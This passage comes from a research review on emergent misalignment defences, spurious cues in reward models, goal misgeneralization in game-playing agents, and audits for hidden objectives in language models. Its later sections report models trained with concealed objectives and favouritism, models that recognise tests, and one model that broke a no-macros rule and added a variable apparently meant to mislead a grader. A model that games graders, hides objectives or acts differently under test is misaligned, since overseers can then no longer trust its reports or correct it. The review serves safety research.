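| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Activations projected during training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Activations projected after training | 0.3% | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 0.397 | 0.99 |

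Projection after training supports the argument most clearly, because it made the model refuse 65 of the 800 general questions and answer only a third of the medical ones properly. Projection during training left more misalignment than GRASP, but the model followed the medical style better. The medical rates are also based on few answers, since 0.5% of 800 is four.

On the political data, GRASP cut the rightward drift by more than half, from 0.137 to 0.061. With GRASP, the model's financial answers were better than after ordinary fine-tuning but well below the original model's. Fine-tuning on these posts made the model worse at the task, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether GRASP preserves a newly learned skill.

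### Changing the data instead

Developers can also add good examples to the training data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared this with several restrictions on training, including preventative steering. They did best with benign examples chosen by the score

s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε),

where L_mis is the average loss of several misaligned models on an answer, L_aligned is an aligned model's loss on it, and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. A high score means that the answer is much less likely under the misaligned models. They also filtered out refusals, because these made the trained model less coherent.

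This selection prevented broad misalignment while still letting the model learn its task. Preventative steering also prevented misalignment in ordinary fine-tuning. But in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores for its own answers, steering could stop it from learning the task. A penalty for departing from the original model made it harder to learn tasks that required very different behaviour.

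However, adding good data can hide a trait without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, its misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when they asked the model to format its answers as a Python string, as in a coding task, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

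A score of zero on the standard questions is therefore weak evidence that the persona is gone. GRASP's zero on insecure code comes from eight such questions, so it doesn't rule out misbehaviour on prompts that resemble the training data. Riché and colleagues did look for such hidden triggers in three of their set-ups, and found many after inoculation prompting but none after training with the simplest inoculation adapter.

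Good data can also repair a model afterwards. Wang and colleagues trained their misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 small steps, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* also found very fast recovery at first, but traced most of it to a difference in response length. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

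### Tracing bad answers to sparse features

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can miss the features that cause a behaviour, because they are not necessarily the ones that change most. It also requires two closely related models. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method developed at OpenAI that needs only the misbehaving model.

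They give the model the same prompt several times and collect pairs of answers, one bad and one acceptable. For each answer, they use attribution to estimate how much its loss would rise if a feature's direction d were set to its average value:

δ = −(∇L·d) · ((a − ā)·d),

where a is the activation at a word of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and ∇L is the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to a. A large positive δ means that the feature made the answer more likely. The researchers average δ over the prompt and subtract the acceptable answer's value from the bad answer's. This cancels much of what the two answers have in common, such as their topic.

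They first tried this with 35 pairs of answers on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They selected the 100 features with the largest differences in attribution and tested each by strengthening or weakening it in a model. Compared with 100 features selected by differences in activation, more of these features changed the amount of misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The results were similar in a test with 148 pairs on a second model, which sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

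The same feature ranked first in both cases. Strengthening it raised misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. The researchers called it the "provocative" feature because the web texts that activated it most were passages of heated political argument. Such a feature could serve as a direction for CAFT, but the researchers tested it only by steering finished models. Blocking it might also affect legitimate political discussion. Because the method needs examples of the bad behaviour, researchers can use it to explain a failure after it occurs but not to predict it.

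### Spurious cues in reward models

Spurious cues can also enter a model through its reward. To make a language model more helpful, developers collect pairs of answers and ask people which they prefer. They then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

A reward model is therefore a classifier of preferred answers, and it can rely on cues such as length, confident wording, neat formatting or flattery. These cues do more than cause errors, because developers next train the language model to produce answers that score well. In the ideal case, this training changes the probability of each answer according to

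new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the longer one scores 0.3 higher because of its length. With β = 0.1, the longer answer becomes e³, or about 20, times as likely as the other. The cue has become something the language model aims for.

### Editing a reward model's features

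In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced a reward model's reliance on formatting without retraining it. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one with Markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold text) and one without. For each sparse feature, they measured the average difference in activation between the two versions and how much that difference varied. They then selected the ten features with large, consistent differences and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

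Six reward models improved their accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, which checks whether style misleads a reward model, while overall performance stayed about the same. A test on one stylistic cue other than formatting also reportedly succeeded.

Most of the formatting features were in the model's first few layers, which suggests that they respond to the Markdown symbols themselves. As with gendered words in biographies, a repair that uses these features can then be compared with a simpler one, stripping the symbols from every answer before scoring it. Sun and colleagues had already done this to make their plain versions. Length and flattery are a better test of internal features because they are harder to remove from an answer.

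*BiasReducer* (2026) addresses reward models' reliance on length, flattery and confidence. It takes the difference between a reward model's representations of the preferred and rejected answers, and trains an autoencoder to express it as a few coordinates. The method assigns one coordinate to each attribute in advance, because an ordinary sparse autoencoder wouldn't show which coordinate represents which attribute. It learns the length coordinate, for example, from natural differences in length and from versions of answers made longer or shorter. Because the attributes have to be chosen beforehand, the method can only separate cues that someone has already thought of.

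*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model built on sparse features from the start. GPT-4o describes what each feature responds to, and the researchers sort the features by whether their activation rises or falls with human preference. This helps people see what the model rewards, but it doesn't separate good reasons from spurious cues. If people tend to choose longer answers, a length feature will count as positive, as a feature for factual accuracy would.

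Internal features can also guide changes to the training data. *SAFER* (2025) identifies sparse features related to safety in a reward model and uses them to decide which preference pairs to alter. The researchers tested the features by using them both to corrupt the preference data and to clean it.

### When one cue replaces another

Removing a cue from the reward can make the language model rely on a different one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this with a small Llama model trained to maximise the score

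r − λ × (number of tokens)/100,

where tokens are words or word fragments and λ is 0, 4 or 8. The length penalty shortened the answers as intended. But the model also began to express more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its score on a multiple-choice exam didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy had stayed at their original levels, so the penalty had caused the shift.

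A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is length + 0.5 × confidence, and both quantities vary across the original model's answers with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, because they include more qualifications. If both are normally distributed and β = 1, the formula for the new probabilities shifts the averages by

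length: 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75
confidence: 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.

The reward for confidence is there from the start, but the longer answers cancel its effect. If we remove length from the reward, average length falls by 0.25 and average confidence rises by 0.5. Someone who checked only the original model would see no sign of overconfidence.

Many methods for repairing reward models use a fixed set of answers to estimate how strongly the score depends on a cue, then subtract that contribution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on such a fixed set can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts reliance to another cue or overcorrects, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. This is because training against the repaired reward changes which answers the language model gives, and the fixed set doesn't show what those changes will be. SteerRM's gain on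 RM-Bench was measured on a fixed set, so it doesn't show how a language model trained with the edited scores would behave.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to certify that it worked. They recommend using the repaired reward to train at least two different language models, or to choose the best of many answers from each. Researchers should then report how length, confidence, flattery and correctness change. The same check is necessary when developers rebalance or relabel the preference data, because a reward model trained on the new data may still reward some other cue.

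## Did looking inside game-playing agents foretell which goals they would pursue?

In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in several video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One of the games, CoinRun, is a good test of internal inspection because other researchers had already looked inside a CoinRun agent and published what they saw, but they did not predict the failure from it. In most later cases too, researchers learned an agent's goal by watching it play changed levels, and looked inside afterwards.

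### The coin feature

CoinRun is a side-view platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies, lava and buzzsaws, and finishes by touching a coin at the far right, next to a wall. Only the coin gives a reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't simply memorise them.

In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues trained a convolutional network on this game until it failed only about one level in 200. The network has two parts, called the actor and the critic. The actor computes the policy, which gives a probability for each action. The critic computes the value function, which estimates the chance of finishing the level, with a small discount for each step still to go. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training but are not used directly to choose actions.

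Hilton and colleagues traced the value back to a middle layer of the network. If a is that layer's activation vector and F computes the value from it, the attribution is

a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα.

They approximated the integral at ten points, much as Marks and colleagues later did for text. The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), so they divide the value among the activations. The researchers then compressed the attributions into a few features and named each one after the game images that activated it most. One feature responded to coins, one to buzzsaws and one to enemies moving left. Coins usually had positive attribution and enemies negative, as expected for an agent trained to collect coins. Once, a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall briefly raised the value from 95% to 98%, and the researchers concluded that the network had mistaken it for a coin.

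To check the features, the researchers edited the network's weights to remove a chosen feature's direction from the next layer's input, using the same projection as linear erasure. The table shows how often each agent failed by hitting a particular hazard over 10,000 levels.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
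| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit impaired the agent's handling of the hazard it targeted and did little other damage, but the impairment was only partial. The buzzsaw edit caused only 39% as many extra failures as making the buzzsaws invisible did. Repeating the edit raised this to about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Both edits targeted hazards, so neither tested whether the agent needed to see the coin.

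### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their own agents on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level unless they bumped into it by accident. The researchers also tested the agent that Hilton and colleagues had published, which behaved the same way. The coin had received positive attribution on ordinary levels, yet the agent ignored it when it was placed elsewhere.

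Hilton and colleagues had already described part of the problem. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value should rise by two percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall, with much the same result on every training level. Attribution can reveal which split a network uses only if its features separate the coin from the wall. But the researchers had named the features from images of ordinary levels, where three different detectors would look alike:

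| What the feature detects | Coin beside the end wall | Coin elsewhere | End wall without a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin | Active | Active | Inactive |
| The end wall | Active | Inactive | Active |
| A coin beside a wall | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

Only the first column occurs in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the matching result for behaviour, that an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may pursue the wrong one elsewhere.

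When Langosco, Koch and colleagues applied Hilton's tools to levels where the coin had been moved, the coin generally no longer had positive attribution. They also extracted new features from these levels. Several included coins, sometimes mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. They called these results somewhat inconclusive, but the results are relevant to SHIFT because the CoinRun agent may have had the kind of context-dependent feature that Marks considered far-fetched for pronouns.

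Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but pointed out several gaps in the follow-up analysis. The published agent had learned on the original version of CoinRun, which shows the agent's velocity in a corner of the screen. The levels with moved coins came from a version without this display, so the agent faced two changes at once. The researchers had also used the new levels both to choose the features and to compute their attribution. The original coin direction might still have had some attribution there, but too little for the method to select it.

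Even a real drop in attribution could have two causes, because attribution depends on how active a feature is and on how strongly the value estimate responds to it. Earlier layers might detect the moved coin less well, or later layers might give it less weight. Hilton suspected a mixture of both. Hilton also warned against naming features by their strongest examples, since most of those examples may show coins even when the feature gives coins only a small weight.

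Hilton and colleagues also proposed in 2020 that interpretable features tend to arise only for properties that vary enough in training, which may help explain why inspection failed here. Agents trained on 100 levels completed about 63% of new levels, and two researchers judged on average 20% of their features interpretable. For agents trained on 100,000 levels, the figures were 99% and 84%. The judgements were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues considered the hypothesis highly unproven. If it is right, spurious cues would be hard to find by inspection, because features would be hardest to read where a cue and the intended goal always coincide. The layout of the levels varied, but the coin was always at the end, so nothing in training would have encouraged a feature for coins in any other place.

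### Testing the actor and the critic separately

Changing the levels gave clearer evidence than attribution. Langosco and colleagues compared the values the critic assigned to 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also made attribution maps from the gradient of the value with respect to each pixel. These highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but the signs of the gradients were often hard to interpret. From the maps alone, they could conclude only that the wall seemed more important and that the coin might matter too.

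They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so an actor that sought those values would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall. Hilton and colleagues had found the coin's positive attribution in the value function, so even a perfect interpretation of that function would have identified the critic's proxy goal, not the one that governed the agent's movements.

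Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and randomising it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere. Agents trained without moved coins still missed the coin slightly less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they may have had a weak tendency to go for it.

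### Misleading signs in other games

An attribution map can highlight the right objects and still suggest the wrong goal. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives an example from Pong. Importance maps for a trained agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agent was aiming the ball past its opponent. The agent beat that opponent easily, but when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, it could no longer return the ball. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the ball's height. The maps correctly showed that the opponent mattered, but not how the agent used it.

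Behaviour can be misleading as well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) studied this choice in a simplified maze, with more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million episodes. It concluded that the agents detected the goal through a particular colour channel of the image. Yellow consists of red and green, so an agent that looks only at the green channel can see a yellow gem but not a red line.

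They tested this explanation by having the agents choose between a green line and a red one. The results correlated clearly with the agents' choices between the gem and the red line, so even an apparent preference for shape came from the choice of channel. This choice was arbitrary and could differ between agents trained identically except for the random seed. Knowing how an agent was trained is therefore not enough to predict its goal, and inspecting that particular agent could in principle help.

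### The maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed internal study of a misgeneralising agent. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent, a network with 3.5 million parameters, to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

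Mini and colleagues first tried to predict this choice from the maze. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. A logistic regression used three facts about each maze:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese.

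The three facts predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy. Always predicting that it would gave 71.4%, so using the facts removed a little over a third of the errors. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese still helped predict the outcome after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. This suggests that cheese that is close on the screen attracts the agent more, even if the route is long.

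This prediction didn't use the network's internals. It also required thousands of games with the cheese outside its usual area, so no one with only the training mazes could have made it.

The researchers then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the agent mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

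The researchers could often redirect the agent by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value. The agent then went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to steer to squares far from the path to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers had not found.

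They could also influence the choice between the two goals. They recorded how the layer's activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, and subtracted that difference while the agent was playing. This made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding the difference didn't make it more likely to. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

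These experiments show that the network represented the intended goal and that the representation influenced its actions. Neither fact would have revealed that the agent would fail to reach the cheese in 28.6% of the test mazes. The researchers also chose this agent because they already knew it misgeneralised. TurnTrout's *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* describes how each team member recorded predictions during the project to guard against hindsight. But those predictions concerned an agent with a known fault, so they don't show that the team could have found the fault by inspection.

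### One set of channels for several goals

A later master's thesis at the University of Cape Town looked for similar channels in an agent with several targets. In the game Heist, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, and then takes a gem. In a maze without locks, it could go straight to any of the four objects, but it still took the blue key first 93% of the time.

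In this network, the same channels responded to all four targets, with a different level of activation for each. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent take the green key first in 94% of games, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52%. According to the thesis, activations are strongly negative at places the agent still has to visit and rise towards zero as it collects the objects, so raising them all imitates a later stage of the game. It is less clear why lowering them should lead to the red key.

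Sparse autoencoders did not separate the targets either. They preserved nearly all of the agent's performance, but their features also responded to several targets at different strengths. A linear classifier could read the current target from one layer with 99.3% accuracy, but SHIFT would have had no "blue key" feature to remove. The thesis covers one small network in one game, and most of its results come from a single point in training, so other agents may represent their goals differently.

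### Faults that inspection did find

The Minecraft agent VPT is the best example of interpretability work uncovering an unexpected goal error. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) first analysed which earlier frames the agent attended to while making a diamond pickaxe. They then tried various interventions, which they credit with revealing that the agent could mistake a villager for a tree trunk. When a villager in brown clothes stood still under green leaves, the agent punched the villager to death. The researchers confirmed the error from the agent's behaviour.

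Inspection is easier when the policy itself is readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policy is a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can follow. In one case study, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava, and neither the goal nor the lava moved during training. The paper uses the tree to detect that the agent had learned the wrong goal, and corrects the fault by retraining on randomised levels. However, this environment was designed to test for misgeneralization, so anyone reading the tree knew what kind of fault to look for.

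### Predicting goals from training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to forecast agents' goals without looking inside the agents. They trained 298 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. Some had one goal throughout, and others switched to a second goal halfway. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first.

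Their model assigns a value to each colour and each shape, and an object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values. The probability of choosing one object over another is calculated from the difference between their values, using the same formula that reward models use for people's preferences.

Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the goal as a whole reaches a fixed target. A simplified example, with every feature equally easy to learn and a target of 4, shows what this implies:

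| Training so far | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When training on the red ring begins, red is already worth 2, so red and ring only have to gain 1 each. The agent ends up valuing crosses above rings, although its latest goal was a ring. Between a blue cross and a blue ring, it would choose the cross 73% of the time. Brown and Young observed these patterns in real agents. Values from the first stage persisted, features that appeared in both goals became stronger, and an established feature held back the learning of a new one.

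The full model also estimates how easily agents pick up each feature and how often they confuse one feature with another. It uses the same 57 parameters for all 298 agents. It predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives the researchers tested, and a version fitted only to agents with one training stage also worked for agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

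The paper's figure of 89.73% measures how consistent the agents' preferences were, not how accurate these forecasts were. The researchers gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, then checked how often the scores predicted which object that agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs.

The forecasts also depend on watching many similar agents choose between objects they never saw together in training. All the agents had the same architecture and did the same type of task, and Brown and Young trained each one with a single random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found differences between seeds, which suggests that a forecast based only on training history will sometimes be wrong about an individual agent.

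### Training agents to pursue the intended goal

In the paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repaired a CoinRun agent with a proprietary method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). Like DivDis, ACE finds several rules that fit the training data and lets a person choose between them. The agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without rewards. ACE then produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, which a person could tell apart by looking at one image for each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of new levels, compared with 59.1% for a standard agent and 55.5% for a simple program that always moved right. An agent that pursued both goals, with no human choice, reached 65.4%. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained with real rewards on moved coins, so it is hard to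 tell how much of the remaining gap ACE could have closed.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, change how training chooses its levels. An agent's regret on a level is

regret = best achievable return − the agent's return.

Suppose the cheese is outside its usual corner in 1% of training mazes, and the return in each maze lies between 0 and 1. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training may not correct this behavior. Minimax regret training uses an adversary that looks for levels where the agent's regret is high. The adversary will keep choosing mazes with moved cheese until the agent learns to go to the cheese. The researchers prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum comes within ε of the best possible return after any shift among the available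 levels.

In experiments with this maze, ordinary training failed until the cheese was moved in about 10% of the levels, while all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% and some at lower rates. The results were worse in Keys and Chests, a game in which the agent collects keys to open chests and only the chests give a reward. When training levels have few keys, agents learn to collect every key they see, even where keys are plentiful and useless. One regret-based method did worse than ordinary training here because it estimated the best achievable return from the agent's past results, often incorrectly. The theorem also assumes that the agent can train on levels where the two goals differ and that the reward there is correct. If none of the available levels separate the goals, the adversary cannot select one that does, unless it can edit a level to move the cheese.

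## How does a proxy goal differ from a spurious input cue?

In CoinRun's original levels, an agent that reached the right-hand end also reached the coin, much as a bird photographed on water was usually a waterbird. The end of the level was a proxy goal, an outcome that coincided with the intended one during training. Proxy goals and spurious cues have a lot in common. An agent's policy works like a classifier that sorts game screens into actions. The two-worlds argument also applies, with rewards in place of labels, so ambiguous training levels can't determine which goal an agent should learn. Adding training examples where the proxy goal and the intended goal don't coincide can help, as it can with spurious cues and labels.

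SHIFT repaired the biography classifier by finding the features behind a spurious cue and removing them. Someone could try to repair an agent the same way, by finding and removing the features behind its proxy goal, but several differences between goals and cues make this harder.

### Tendencies with no matching feature

A spurious cue is a property of the input, so a classifier can rely on it only if some part of the network responds to it. An agent can have a proxy goal that corresponds to nothing in the input. Suppose an agent has four actions and picks each with a probability proportional to e^score. The score for moving right is 3 plus whatever the network's features add, and the other scores have no such bonus. With every feature at zero, the agent still moves right with probability

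e³ / (e³ + 3) = 87%.

The tendency comes from a constant in the weights, so ablating features won't remove it and attribution won't trace it to any feature. The CoinRun agent may have had such a tendency, since it ran straight through the end wall when researchers made the wall permeable.

### Goals that depend on context

A goal may affect behaviour only in particular situations, and the features behind it can stay inactive until an auditor happens to create such a situation. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have hidden behaviours and gave an AI agent tools for finding them. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic but treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped the agent find this. Three of them read the model's activations on 50 general questions, which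 probably contained nothing to trigger the favouritism. The agent did much better with a behavioural tool that had the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) reports a similar effect in models trained to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. A model could refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret appeared in the activations for only some responses.

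### Actions that change later inputs

An agent's actions determine much of what it meets later, whereas a classifier's answer about one image doesn't affect which image comes next. Suppose a proxy goal has a 2% chance of pulling an agent off the intended route at each step, and the agent can't find its way back. The chance that it is still on the route after 100 steps is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A classifier with a 2% error rate would still be right on 98% of images. An ablation that measures only a proxy goal's effect on single actions could therefore make the proxy look harmless.

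Wrong actions are also harder to interpret than wrong labels, because an agent's actions depend on both its goal and how it represents its surroundings. Researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, cross mazes drawn as text, and trained a small network to reconstruct each maze from the model's activations. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 58% would have been optimal in the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model often had the right goal but misrepresented the maze. The reconstructions were only about 70% accurate, though, and some of their errors may have come from the small network.

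In other mazes, the researchers placed a key that opened nothing, and 75% of the model's suboptimal moves took it towards the key. This behavior looks more like a proxy goal. The researchers suspect that the model learned it from training data about games, where keys are usually worth collecting.

### Removing one proxy and leaving another

If the background is removed from a bird classifier's score, the remaining features still describe birds. An agent, however, may need the misleading feature to act competently. The Pong agent, for example, couldn't return the ball without seeing its opponent's paddle. Even if an agent remains competent without that feature, it may switch to another proxy, as when a penalty on length made a language model overconfident.

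For an audit in 2025, Marks and other researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models, to have a hidden objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

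Removing a chocolate feature would stop only one of these behaviours. Removing the features for all 47 could still leave the model with the general aim of pleasing reward models, so it could act on the other five preferences, which appeared only in the documents.

### Agents that recognise a test

Photographs of waterbirds on land will expose a classifier that relies on water in the background. A similar test may not expose a capable agent's proxy goal, because the agent may behave well whenever its inputs look like a test. If every example that evaluators construct to separate the proxy from the intended goal also looks like a test, an agent that pursues the intended goal only when tested will give the same answers as one that always pursues it. More tests of the same kind won't distinguish the two.

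Capable models seem to represent their evaluators. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this with natural language autoencoders, in which one copy of a model describes an activation vector in words and another copy tries to reconstruct the vector from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview broke an instruction not to use macros in a script and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The autoencoder described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model never mentioned this in its output.

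The descriptions also suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% in real conversations. These rates don't show that recognising a test changed the model's behaviour.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) also questions what the descriptions mean. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the measured awareness of being tested, but this would also happen if the activations only encoded how artificial a prompt looked. A description can contain enough information to reconstruct an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

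### Discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers

Two models that behave the same in every available test may reach their answers differently. In 2024, Marks proposed judging such models by how they reach their answers, an approach he called cognition-based oversight. One of his main concerns was a model that has learned to produce whatever evaluators will approve of, when they can't tell that its output is bad.

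To make the problem precise, he restricted it to classifiers. Two classifiers C₁ and C₂ are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs if

C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in the set.

Two models can agree on every available labelled example even though only one works in the intended way. The task is to find out which will be more accurate on a wider range of inputs, without using labelled examples on which they disagree, since those would make the problem trivial. Checking whether two classifiers behave identically only requires comparing their answers, but for chatbots or agents it would depend on how well people can judge the outputs.

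The biography experiment had one classifier to judge instead of two. Marks thinks this made the task harder because there was no good classifier to compare it with.

He expects SHIFT to fail at distinguishing "true" from "true according to smart humans". Researchers could probably find the features behind each classifier's answers, but telling those features apart may be as hard as the original problem.

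The feature for truth and the feature for human belief differ only on statements that people can't reliably check, and there they mislead the person inspecting them. When people wrongly believe a statement, the feature for human belief is active, as that person expects, and the feature for truth is not, so the better feature looks faulty. Other features might still reveal the bad classifier. For example, Marks would be suspicious of a classifier that used the apparent intelligence of the person asking to decide its answer, and not just to phrase it.

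Marks proposed two ways forward, one of which is to find better ways of interpreting features. People usually interpret a feature from the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes, so they face the same ambiguity as with the whole classifier. He suggested also looking at how features interact in circuits. For instance, a feature for human belief might draw on features for people and their sources of information, while a feature for truth might not. He and his colleagues had catalogued thousands of circuits automatically, but he considered the results rough and didn't know whether such a catalogue would help.

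The other is to look for problems where the features are easy to read even though the behaviour is hard to judge. Marks's main example is measurement tampering, where a system makes its sensors report success without achieving it. In the guarded vault example, the bad classifier must always depend on features for cameras, while the good one has less reason to. Marks thinks solving this problem would be almost as useful as solving the one about truth, and that it is a good test of whether interpretability tools work. The contrast would be weaker if the good classifier also used camera images as evidence, because an auditor would have to work out what it used them for.

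### Audits for hidden objectives

Researchers can test whether internal tools reveal goals by planting an objective in a model and asking others to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model trained to please reward models, and three identified it. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success relied crucially on access to the training data. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) notes, however, that prefilling, a behavioural method in which the investigator writes the start of the model's answer, recovered partial hints about the objective.

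AI agents later repeated the audit in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. But agents with a sparse autoencoder succeeded only if the autoencoder's training data had included the documents about the fictional study, so the autoencoder may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for those documents.

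Natural language autoencoders reduced this dependence. With one of them, agents without access to the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with only other tools. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text revealed features for individual cues, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but none for the goal that connected them, which was to exploit a reward model. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from a later layer often mentioned particular preferences but never reward models.

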